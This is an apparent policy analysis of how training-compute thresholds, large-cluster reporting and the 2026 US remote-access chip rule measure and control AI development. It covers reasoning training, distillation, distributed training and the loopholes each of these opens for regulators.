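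| Test | GPT-4o | o1-high |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 48% | 77% |
| MATH Level 5 (competition mathematics) | 50% | 95% |

o1's reasoning training probably took less than 10 percent of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. A model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could undergo the same training and stay below the European threshold. Epoch estimates that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. But OpenAI has not confirmed which model o1 is based on or how much compute its training took. Part of the improvement comes from the time o1 spends on each answer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training.

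DeepSeek has published more about its models. R1-Zero, a reasoning model based on V3, went from 10 to 71 percent on a mathematics competition after 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning. According to Epoch, the reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much compute as V3's pre-training.

More reasoning training doesn't always bring gains as large as o1's, which came with only a small addition to total training compute. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for pre-training. That would be roughly 10²⁶ FLOP for the reinforcement learning alone, but it doesn't seem to have improved Grok 4 much. Total training compute was therefore a poor guide to how much either model improved.

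A more capable model can use less training compute than a weaker one. Epoch AI has found that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released that February, although GPT-5 was more capable. A reporting threshold set between the two amounts would have covered only GPT-4.5.

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model to imitate the internal outputs of a larger "teacher." DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the training compute. At the same ratio, a teacher trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP could produce a student trained with 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both general thresholds, 10²⁵ and 10²⁶. DistilBERT was a small model for simpler tasks, so the ratio may not carry over, but distillation has become common, and Meta used it to train its smaller Llama 4 models. Regulators usually count only the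 compute used to train the student, even though much of what the student can do comes from the teacher.

Developers also train reward models, which score another model's attempts during reinforcement learning. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI researchers partly credited such models for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. Most rules leave out the compute used to build reward models.

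### Extra computation after training

A model can also become more capable after training if it uses more compute for each answer. It can reason for longer, or produce many answers and choose the best. Ord cites an estimate that increasing inference compute tenfold is equivalent to increasing pre-training compute three to ten times. He gives the example of a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that performs like one trained with 10²⁷ when it uses 10,000 times as much compute per task.

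That illustrative example assumes that 10,000 times the inference compute is worth 1,000 times the pre-training compute, but the estimate allows anything from 81 to 10,000 times. At 81, the model would perform as if its training had taken 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the European threshold but below the American ones. The gains also tend to level off after inference compute has grown by a few factors of ten. Still, OpenAI's o3 could already use 10,000 times as much compute on a task as o1-mini, the company's smallest reasoning model.

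Extra inference is expensive for a company that serves millions of users, but someone who wants to misuse a model may need only a few very good answers. An attacker could use 100,000 times the normal compute on a single question about a weapon. A training threshold can't cover this, because the person asking decides how much compute to use after the developer files its report. Chips like the H20, with a low TPP but fast memory, suit this kind of heavy inference.

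Giving a model tools, such as web search or the ability to run its own programs, also improves its performance on many tasks without changing its training compute. Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, which makes Anthropic's Claude model much better at programming by connecting it to other software.

Erben and colleagues think that inference after release is outside the purpose of a threshold for developers. That is reasonable for deciding who has to report, as long as the evaluation that follows is realistic. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires developers to account for inference compute in their evaluations, but this helps only with models above the threshold or those the Commission has classified individually.

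### What belongs in the total

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation. Recital 111, in the Act's introduction, explains that this includes activities meant to improve the model before release, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material written by a model). The recital doesn't specify how to count the computation these activities use.

Erben and colleagues propose counting a computation as training compute if it changes the final model's parameters, or if it produces training material that depends on the model's current state. They test this on AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. Searching for one good move took about 5.4 × 10¹³ operations, and learning from that move took about 10¹¹. They would count the search because it depended on what the program had learned so far. Leaving it out would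 omit more than 99 percent of the operations. Reinforcement learning for language models raises the same issue, because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them.

They would leave out failed experiments, because these don't contribute directly to the final model. They would also leave out synthetic data that other developers could reuse, which is hard to reconcile with Recital 111. Generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about a quarter of the pre-training compute budget. For a model with the same proportions and a total of 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, leaving out that quarter would lower the count to 8.3 × 10²⁴, under the threshold. But counting synthetic data is difficult. A developer might generate 100 answers and keep only the best one, and the finished dataset wouldn't show how much compute the other 99 took.

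Combining models creates another problem. A developer could train ten models with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and use them as the starting point for one mixture-of-experts model. Together the ten took 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but Erben and colleagues recommend counting only the compute of the largest, which is below the European threshold. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute, though they have seen no evidence that anyone does.

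To limit paperwork, the proposal would also let developers skip detailed records for techniques that together make up less than 20 percent of total compute, unless the regulator asks for them. This exemption makes sense given how rough compute estimates are, but techniques that use little compute can still add significant capability. By Epoch's estimate, the reasoning training that turned GPT-4o into o1 would have fallen under the limit. The regulator could ask for records of such a technique only if it already knew about it.

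Very short number formats could cause an even larger undercount. Erben and colleagues generally count all operations equally, whatever the format, but for BitNet, an experimental design that stores each parameter in about one bit, they suggest that the 6 in the standard formula could fall as low as 0.16. A model the size of Llama 3.1 would then count as 10²⁴ FLOP instead of 3.8 × 10²⁵. They get the 0.16 by comparing how much energy the operations use rather than how many there are. If regulators accepted this method, a more efficient chip could lower a model's official total without making the model less capable.

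Even the last step of the calculation isn't settled. The main text tells developers to report both estimates and combine them with the geometric mean, while the appendix recommends the harmonic mean. Suppose the two estimates are 7.5 × 10²⁴ and 1.35 × 10²⁵, a gap within the normal disagreement between estimates. The geometric mean is just above 10²⁵ and the harmonic mean is below it. The choice of mean would then decide whether the law presumes a systemic risk, even though a difference of a few percent doesn't affect a model's capability.

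### When to report

A developer can estimate the total compute before training begins, since it has to reserve the chips and plan the run. Erben and colleagues recommend notifying the Commission once the developer has committed the hardware to the final run, which they place between a few days and two weeks before the start. Before that point, the developer's plans may still change. If the developer waits until the end of training, two to six months later, the Commission has no time to prepare.

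This assumes a training run has a definite beginning. Some developers may instead train continuously, updating an existing model for as long as they use it. The model's total training compute would then rise gradually past the threshold, with no single decision to report. Erben and colleagues suggest that developers give notice when they commit to a training plan they expect to cross the threshold within a set period.

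The same difficulty arises when one company releases a model and another continues its training. The second company has to add its own compute to the compute used for the original training, which the first company may not have published.

### How to check a declared figure

A regulator can first compare the two methods. If the number of parameters and tokens implies 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP but the chips could have performed only 10²⁴ in the stated time, at least one figure is wrong. The regulator can make a third estimate from the developer's energy use. Erben and colleagues would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence that a developer had broken the rules. That margin is very generous, because they also report that the methods normally agree to within a factor of two, and the European and American thresholds differ by a factor of ten.

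Comparing the estimates can catch mistakes, but it is weak against fraud because all the data come from the developer. A company that wants to hide half of its training can leave out half the tokens and half the chip hours, and the two estimates will still agree.

Cloud companies could provide independent evidence of how much compute a customer used. They know how many chips the customer rented and for how long, which sets an upper limit. They can often tell a training run from other work by how the chips are connected. However, about 75 percent of data centers are outside Europe, so the Commission would need help from other governments or from the companies themselves. The check is also of little use when the developer owns the data center, and a customer can split its work among several cloud companies.

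Newer hardware makes it harder for outsiders to estimate total training compute from the number of chips. If they assume 16-bit numbers when the developer used 8-bit numbers, their estimate is too low by a factor of two on the H100 and by a factor of more than four on Rubin.

### How to find an undeclared run

If a developer reports nothing, the regulator has no figures to compare. Erben and colleagues suggest looking first for companies with enough hardware, using either rules that require cloud providers to identify their large customers or a register of large clusters. This narrows the search, but a large cluster can also be used for inference or many smaller training runs.

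Regulators could also use a model's test results to estimate its training compute. They could investigate if a model performs much better than its declared compute would suggest, or if a company that has declared no training runs releases a very capable model. But a developer can also get such results honestly through distillation or reasoning training. As these techniques improve, high scores become weaker evidence of how much compute was used.

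Employees may be the most practical source of information, because they know what their company has trained. The AI Act extends the EU's existing whistleblower protections to people who report violations of the Act. Chips that record their own activity for inspectors would be a more reliable technical solution, but Erben and colleagues write that the technology isn't ready and would need cooperation from governments and chipmakers around the world.

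Few developers publish their training compute, and outside estimates for the closed models of 2026 are scarce. Even for o1, Epoch had to guess which model it was based on. The public therefore can't check which of this year's leading models are above 10²⁶ FLOP and has to rely on what the developers disclose.

### The threshold as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that training compute is a poor measure of risk. Compute predicts a model's errors on text, those errors partly predict its capabilities, and the capabilities partly predict its risks, so the connection weakens at each step. They argue that a threshold should be used only to select models for closer examination, and that the safety measures a developer has to take should depend on tests of the model itself.

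Regulators use similar filters elsewhere. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some platforms of that size do much less harm than some smaller ones, but regulators can easily check the number of users and use it to decide where to start.

A filter for AI models has to work before anyone can test the model, and training compute meets this requirement. A benchmark requires a finished model, and a developer can train a model to do badly on it. Training compute is also easy to calculate, and a developer can't reduce it without giving up some capability unless it finds a better method. A compute threshold spares most small companies because compute costs money. In 2024, Heim and Koessler estimated the cost of 10²⁶ operations at about $70 million, based on optimistic rental prices.

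This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models. The developer of such a model has to file a notification and run some tests, and under the AI Act can then try to show that the model poses no systemic risk. But the Act also requires developers to reduce risks and protect their models, which goes beyond filtering. Heim and Koessler want the code of practice to adjust those duties to the test results.

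The defense is weaker for dangerous models below the threshold, because a model that the filter misses may never get the closer look. Heim and Koessler wrote in August 2024 that fine-tuning usually took about 1 percent as much compute as pre-training, and they recommended counting only pre-training. They expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. OpenAI announced o1 the following month. Counting only pre-training would now leave out later training equal to a fifth of R1-Zero's base compute and about half of Grok 4's total. The European and Californian laws handle this better because both count later training.

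However, Heim and Koessler also cite estimates that post-training can improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would, and they suggest setting the threshold about a factor of ten lower to allow for future improvements. A regulator worried about models at the level of 10²⁶ FLOP would then choose 10²⁵, the same as the European threshold. The American state laws leave no such margin if concern begins at 10²⁶.

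How much the filter misses also depends on who develops the models. The largest companies apply the new techniques to their largest models, and Epoch AI and Ord both expect the most capable models to keep using the most compute. A company that distills a small model from its own large one will usually have crossed the threshold with the large one. In California, that makes the company a covered developer, though it doesn't have to publish a report on the small model. In the EU, the rules may not cover the large model if the company never releases it there. The filter works worst for a company that starts with someone else's model and uses little compute to make it more capable, through reasoning training or by training it on a stronger model's answers.

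In the EU, the Commission can also reach such a company by classifying its model by capabilities or impact. It can do this without changing the threshold, but it needs to know that the model exists and have people who can test it. Ord notes that California's SB 53 doesn't let regulators switch to a capability test, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations is outside that law however well it performs.

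## Reporting of large computing clusters

A cluster report covers who has a cluster's chips, where they are and how fast they can work, while a training report covers one use of a developer's chips. The owner can switch the chips between training and inference without buying anything.

Regulators have reasons to want both training reports and cluster reports. Training reports help them identify the models they should examine. With cluster reports, they can see who could start a large training run before it begins, and check what developers declare. Cluster reports also cover chips that developers use for inference, which training totals leave out.

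### The 2023 order and the 2024 proposal

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had a threshold for clusters as well as one for training runs. According to its text in the Federal Register (2023), anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" had to report that it existed, where it was and how much computing power it had. A cluster counted if it met three conditions:

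- Its machines were all in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them "transitively," which means that two machines could belong to the same cluster through a third.
- It had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second for training AI.

Running at 40 percent of its peak speed, a cluster at the reporting threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second would reach the order's training threshold of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days.

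The order set these conditions temporarily and directed the Commerce Department to define its own and update them regularly. In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models, and in September it proposed a permanent rule (Federal Register, 2024). Companies would have had to email BIS every quarter about any cluster above the threshold that they had acquired or planned to acquire in the next six months. BIS would then have sent them questions to answer within 30 days. A company with nothing new to report would have had to confirm this for seven more quarters before it could stop reporting.

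The rule would have applied to American citizens and companies, including the companies' foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. It would have covered a cluster in Malaysia that belonged to the branch of an American company, but not one that belonged to a company incorporated there. BIS also changed the definition of a cluster:

| Condition | 2023 order | 2024 proposal |
|---|---|---|
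| Location | a single data center | none |
| Networking | over 100 gigabits per second | over 300 gigabits per second |
| Peak speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | more than 10²⁰ operations per second |
| Sparse rates | no rule | excluded |
| Number format | no rule | no rule |

The higher networking figure makes little difference inside a data center. NVIDIA's Blackwell racks have a 400-gigabit port for every GPU, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, so they meet either version of the condition.

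Neither the order nor the proposed rule is in force. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) was still listed as a proposed rule in February 2026. BIS had based the reporting duty on the Defense Production Act, which lets the government collect information about industries important to national defense. That law remains in force, so a later administration could probably revive the rule without asking Congress for new powers.

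### How many chips reach the threshold

The threshold is set in operations per second, but neither version specifies a number format. With 16-bit numbers, it takes about 101,000 H100s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second. With 4-bit numbers, it takes about 7,400 B300s, based on the TPP of 54,000 that the National Law Review gives, which equals 13.5 quadrillion operations per second per chip. NVIDIA's figure for Blackwell Ultra is 15 quadrillion, which lowers the number to about 6,700. The table uses NVIDIA's dense rates.

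| Chips needed for 10²⁰ operations per second | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 101,000 | 50,500 | – |
| Blackwell | 40,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 40,000 | 20,000 | 6,700 |
| Rubin | 25,000 | 5,700 | 2,900 |

The number of chips falls by a factor of 15, from 101,000 H100s to 6,700 Blackwell Ultras. Faster hardware accounts for a factor of 2.5, and the switch from 16-bit to 4-bit arithmetic for the remaining factor of 6.

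Because the threshold doesn't specify a number format, it is also unclear who has to report. Suppose a company owns a cluster of 15,000 Blackwell Ultras. The cluster is below the threshold at 16 and 8 bits but at more than twice the threshold at 4 bits. "Theoretical maximum" suggests that the company should use the 4-bit rate. But the definition also says "for training AI," and the company could reply that it trains only in longer formats. BIS's proposal specified that a multiply-accumulate computation counts as two operations, but not which format to use.

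BIS could have solved the problem by specifying 16-bit operations or by using aggregate TPP, as it now does for rented compute. Either definition would settle whether a given cluster met the threshold, but the threshold would still become outdated as chips improved. A cluster of 101,000 H100s has an aggregate TPP of 1.6 billion. It takes only 11,400 Rubins to match that total, and 25,000 to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits.

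In early 2025, a cluster at the threshold was one of the largest in the world. At the power per chip that Colossus used, 101,000 H100s draw about 150 megawatts, while 2,900 Rubin GPUs in NVIDIA's reference design need only about 7 megawatts and fill 40 racks. The largest sites are now far above the threshold. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta can perform 3 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second at 30 percent of peak. That implies a peak of about 10²¹, ten times the threshold.

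### Training across several sites

The order counted only machines in a single data center, but large developers have begun to train models across several. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes "distributed" training, in which one developer coordinates distant sites, from "decentralised" training, in which many contributors supply the chips. It gives OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as an example of distributed training and Grok 3 as a model that xAI trained at a single site.

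Google trained its first Gemini model across several data centers, though Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* notes that the number of sites and the distances between them are unclear. It also quotes Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, who says Microsoft has signed more than $10 billion in contracts with fiber companies to connect its data centers. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among nearby buildings, according to Epoch AI, and in May 2025 NVIDIA tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 kilometers apart.

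The usual way to split training across sites is data parallelism. Each site has a full copy of the model and processes its own share of the training text. The sites then combine their proposed changes to the parameters, update their copies and start the next step. They need very fast links because they exchange data at every step.

Epoch AI worked out whether data centers at separate sites could together support a training run that uses 10 gigawatts. Its plan spreads 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connects them with 4,800 kilometers of fiber, at 6 million gigabits per second. Sending data between the sites would add at most five days to a 100-day run. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. This is a feasibility study, and nobody has built such a network. Epoch expects companies to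 prefer a single campus when they can get enough power for one, because a network has more points of failure and needs permits in many places.

The single-site condition would have left little unreported in this case. The smallest of the 23 sites would have about 110,000 GPUs and, at the speed Epoch assumes, six times the threshold, so the owner would have had to report every site separately and officials could have added them up. A company with many medium-sized sites, however, might not have to report any of them. Ten data centers with peak speeds of 9 × 10¹⁹ operations per second would each be below the threshold, but together, at 40 percent of peak, they could perform 10²⁶ operations in a little over three days.

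BIS's 2024 version would have counted these ten sites as one cluster if links of more than 300 gigabits per second connected them. But a newer training method, DiLoCo, works with much slower links. Each site trains on its own for many steps, then sends the others only the accumulated change to its copy of the model. According to Epoch AI, sites in the original 2023 experiments could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

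Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google DeepMind used a later version to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. That is less than 2 percent of the speed in BIS's proposal, which would have treated the four regions as separate clusters. In tests with Google's Gemma 4 models, the method averaged 64.1 percent accuracy, compared with 64.4 percent for conventional training. The sites don't have to wait for each other, and the system can combine different generations of chips. The research paper, *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), reports that the method also works for mixture-of-experts models and does not interfere with later training. However, a 12-billion-parameter model is small, and DeepMind's comparison of the methods' bandwidth needs comes from simulated runs.

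### Training over the internet

Volunteers and small companies have trained models over ordinary internet connections. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes what it reports to be the largest such run, which produced a 72-billion-parameter model from about 1.1 trillion tokens. Anyone with at least eight NVIDIA B200s could join or leave during the run. Participants sent only the largest changes to the parameters, in 2-bit form, which cut traffic by a factor of more than 146. A validator tested samples of their work to catch mistakes and cheating.

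Eight B200s have less than a thousandth of the computing power in the order's definition, even counted at 4-bit precision, so no cluster rule of this kind would cover a participant that small. The whole run took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the standard formula, roughly 5 percent of the European training threshold. The model scored 67.1 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6 percent for Meta's Llama 2 70B, but it did worse on some other tests. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so the comparison shows that the method works at this size but not that it can produce a leading model.

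Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest training runs conducted over the internet used about 1,000 times less compute than the leading models. Their compute was growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading models, and at those rates they would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch thinks this is unlikely to happen this decade, because the networks would have to attract far more chips and training becomes less efficient as participants join. Going from one participant to eight has about the same effect as losing a third of the compute.

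*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more pessimistic about monitoring, warning that if distributed training keeps growing, governments could within a decade lose the ability to physically detect frontier training runs. It also compares developers who split a training run among cloud providers to stay below a reporting threshold with money launderers who divide a large deposit into small ones.

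A network smaller than those used to train frontier models can still matter to regulators. Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulated proteins, reached 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second at its peak. Epoch AI calculates that an AI network of that speed could perform 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the European training threshold.

Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out than pre-training, because machines can generate attempts separately, using a slightly outdated copy of the model. To train INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, the company Prime Intellect collected attempts from more than 800 machines or groups of machines. Generating these attempts took four times as much compute as adjusting the parameters. A regulator that looks only for large clusters could therefore find the machines that adjust the parameters but miss most of the hardware used in training.

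### Who can see large clusters now

Without a reporting rule, the public depends mainly on what companies choose to announce. Companies often give a site's power in megawatts because they need electricity, permits and investors. Epoch AI adds satellite images and permit documents, which can show a site's size and construction progress but not which chips are inside. In December 2025, it estimated that Anthropic's New Carlisle site, one of the largest, had the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s. That was less than 2 percent of the AI compute it counted worldwide, so knowing the biggest sites is not enough to know where most of the chips are.

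Electricity use is easier for officials to measure than computing power. The European Union's Energy Efficiency Directive requires data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their energy use, whether or not they run AI. A later White House order on data center permits applies to projects that need more than 100 megawatts for AI.

As chips improve, a fixed threshold in operations per second covers smaller and smaller sites, while a fixed threshold in megawatts lets owners of unreported sites have more and more compute. At Colossus's power per chip, 100 megawatts supported about 67,000 H100s, with a combined 16-bit peak of 6.6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second. NVIDIA's design for Rubin reaches 1.6 × 10²⁰ with the same power.

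Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced on November 12, 2026, that a planned law would require data centers to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import, as The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports. The government also wants to know where each data center is and who operates it. Malaysia has approved 117 data center projects, and 55 are operating. Johari said some companies had rented space in local data centers, imported GPUs and then sent them abroad.

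He later limited the plan to GPUs under American export controls, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026). The register would therefore leave out chips designed to fall just below the American thresholds, even if a site had thousands of them. The Digital Ministry expects to bring the bill to Parliament in 2027.

Comparing imports with electricity use can reveal a site that bought thousands of chips but draws almost no power. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* explains that this comparison can't give an exact count. NVIDIA rates the H100 and H200 at 700 watts and the B200 at 1,000, but chips often use less, and processors, storage, networking and cooling add an amount that varies from site to site. Newly imported chips may also sit uninstalled for months. The article concludes that reliable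 checks would require either counts by inspectors or a way to track each chip. Johari hasn't said whether operators must disclose models and serial numbers or whether officials will visit.

### Cost, confidentiality and security

The burden of reporting is the weakest objection, at least for the companies BIS had in mind. BIS estimated that no more than 15 companies exceeded its thresholds in 2024 and that together they would spend 5,000 hours a year on the reports, or about 330 hours each for 15 companies. Even when performance is counted at 4-bit precision, the smallest Blackwell cluster above the threshold has 139 racks, which would cost about $420 million at the $3 million per rack that Epoch AI assumes. The burden would be a stronger objection if the threshold stayed the same for years and began to cover companies far from the frontier.

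Security is a more serious concern. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it. A spy who obtained the reports would learn which companies planned new clusters and how they protected their models. The locations are less secret, since a site that draws hundreds of megawatts is hard to hide. A regulator could reduce the risk by keeping a basic register of owners, locations and computing power, and either storing the answers about security measures separately or not collecting them.

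The Defense Production Act already forbids the government to publish such information unless the president finds that withholding it would harm national defense. In Malaysia, the ministry lacks details about Chinese customers partly because most operators have signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that the authorities should first set up a secure way to report. Some operators, Tan noted, also provide only the building, power and cooling, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

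## Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that can't buy a controlled chip may still be able to rent one through remote access. It sends its data and programs to a cloud provider and gets back a trained model or answers, while the chip stays in the provider's data center. For years, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) held that a provider selling computing power this way isn't exporting anything. Since November 19, 2026, it has required a license for chips going to foreign data centers that rent out large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, and it now claims that its older rules already covered some of these rentals.

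### Why renting did not count as an export

American export controls apply to commodities, software and technology. A cloud provider doesn't ship or transmit any of these to its customer, so BIS advised that the regulations didn't cover the service of providing computational capacity. The law firm WilmerHale's client alert *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes this advice as widely cited for cloud computing in general.

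The October 2023 chip rule made the position less clear. It required a license for chips sent to third countries "for an entity" with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another D:5 country. This clearly covered a Chinese company's own data center in Malaysia, but it was unclear whether it also covered a Malaysian company's data center with a Chinese tenant. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular top-ten importers of advanced AI chips in these years, as data centers there bought chips and rented them to Chinese companies. The article adds that some of the chips were probably diverted to China.

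### Attempts to cover rented chips, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The rule would not have prohibited any rentals, and BIS never finalized it.

BIS's AI Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (January 2025), added a license requirement for the weights of certain advanced models that their developers keep private. A customer could still train such a model on rented chips but might need a license to send the weights to another country. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) explains that a cloud provider could be guilty of aiding and abetting a violation. In such cases, BIS expected the provider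 to ask whether the customer intended to export the model and, if necessary, to apply for a license.

Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarizes a policy statement that BIS issued in May 2025, when it gave up enforcing the Diffusion Rule. The statement covered cloud providers that train models for companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. Supplying chips to such a provider was a "red flag," a warning sign that the exporter has to resolve before going ahead. But the statement was about weapons of mass destruction and military intelligence, so a Chinese company that rented chips to train an ordinary commercial model still appeared to be within the law.

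In January 2026, BIS required screening of remote users for H200 sales, but the requirement applies only to the Chinese buyer's own cloud customers (Federal Register, 2026). In May, BIS issued guidance on the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies. These subsidiaries already needed a license to receive controlled chips in any country, but a company that rents chips doesn't receive them, so the status of rented chips remained unsettled.

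### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has considered a more direct solution. The Remote Access Security Act would amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers, to let BIS restrict cloud access to controlled technology as well as exports of it. The House of Representatives passed the bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026.

BIS had called for the bill's passage, but WilmerHale reported in mid-November that the bill had still not become law. A new Congress convenes on January 3, 2027, with Democratic majorities in both chambers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). If the bill has not become law by then, it will lapse, and supporters would have to reintroduce it and pass it through both chambers.

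### What the November 2026 rule requires

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule without the new law. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, so it took effect on publication. It uses "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a presidential order now requires the term.

The rule doesn't require a license for each rental contract. It attaches the requirement to the chip, and a company needs a license to export, re-export or transfer one within a foreign country if four conditions are met:

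- The item is an advanced chip under code 3A090, a computer that contains one under 4A090, or related software or technology. High-bandwidth memory sold separately is exempt.
- Its destination is a data center in any country outside the United States.
- The data center provides, or will provide, access to more than 12 million aggregate TPP to or for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or Country Group D:5, which has 22 members.
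- The company making the sale or transfer has "knowledge" of this.

In export law, knowing something includes being aware that it is highly probable, so a chip seller can have knowledge without having seen the rental contract. If a new data center in Johor has no local customers and advertises only in Chinese, the seller may already know enough to need a license.

BIS reviews applications case by case, and none of its license exceptions apply. BIS can also notify an individual company that it needs a license for a particular customer or destination. According to WilmerHale, the requirement applies to anyone who possesses the hardware or is responsible for it, even if an American company operates the data center.

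Manufacturers can't escape the rule by building American chips into foreign servers. The de minimis provisions of export law normally exempt foreign products with only a small share of controlled American content. Holland & Knight explains that companies can't rely on these provisions if they have reason to know that someone will use the product in a way the new rule restricts.

### Twelve million aggregate TPP in hardware

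The National Law Review calculated how many chips of each kind, except Rubin, are needed to exceed a combined TPP of 12 million. The next table adds Rubin, with a TPP of 140,000, and shows how long the chips would take to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, the European training threshold, at 40 percent of their peak speed.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP, 16-bit | Days for 10²⁵ FLOP, 8-bit |
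|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 | 386 | 193 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 385 | 193 |
| B300 | 54,000 | 223 | 577 | 288 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 | 841 | 192 |

Newer chips give a customer at the threshold no more 16-bit speed, and the B300 and Rubin give it less. A customer that trains in 16 bits on B300s uses part of its allowance on 4-bit speed it doesn't need. Whatever the chip, 12 million aggregate TPP allows at most 7.5 × 10¹⁷ operations per second at 16 bits and twice that at 8 bits. This limit makes aggregate TPP a more durable measure than the cluster threshold in the 2023 executive order, which didn't specify a number format.

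Faster chips make the hardware smaller and harder to notice. The 758 H100s fill 95 servers and, at Colossus's power per chip, draw about 1.1 megawatts. The 86 Rubins fill one rack and part of a second and draw about 0.2 megawatts in NVIDIA's reference design. In its May 2025 guidance, BIS told exporters to look closely at data centers above 10 megawatts. A 10-megawatt site can run about 4,000 Rubins, 47 times the new threshold.

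The threshold is low compared with the Diffusion Rule, which would have let a customer import up to 26.9 million TPP each year without a license, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). Under that rule, a data center could have added about 1,700 H100s every year. The new threshold covers all the chips a data center makes available to the restricted companies, no matter when they arrived, and doesn't reset each year.

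The threshold is also low compared with the clusters that developers use for pre-training. Colossus had an aggregate TPP of about 3.2 billion in March 2025, more than 260 times the threshold. Even the 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used to train V3 exceed it, with a total of 32 million. A Chinese developer renting compute just below the threshold would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 16 bits.

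Compute just below the threshold is more valuable for other uses, such as reasoning training, which can greatly improve a model. Epoch AI estimates that reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth as much compute as pre-training, though OpenAI has not published the figure. For a model pre-trained with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth is 9 × 10²³ FLOP, which takes 35 days at the threshold. A Chinese company could pre-train a model at home and rent chips abroad for reasoning training without needing a license under the new section.

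A company could also serve many users with the 94 servers that fit under the threshold, which hold 752 H100s. With the 70-billion-parameter model and half a gigabyte per conversation, each server can hold more than a thousand conversations, so all 94 could handle over 94,000 at once. BIS says the rule is meant to prevent the chips it covers from being used to run advanced models as well as train them, but aggregate TPP does not measure memory. Four Groq 3 racks are also below the threshold, and they have about 60 times the memory bandwidth of those 752 H100s.

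Chips outside 3A090 don't appear to count toward aggregate TPP. NVIDIA's H20 is below the 2023 thresholds, so a foreign data center could rent out any number of H20s without reaching 12 million.

### How to count rented compute

Rentals are harder to measure than sales because customers share machines, come and go, and use several sites. Aggregate TPP is a peak speed, so it doesn't reflect how long a customer uses the chips. A customer with access to 800 H100s for one hour is above the threshold, while one who uses 700 for a year is below it. At 40 percent of their 16-bit peak, the 700 chips would perform about 8.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP in that year, thousands of times as much as the 800 would in an hour.

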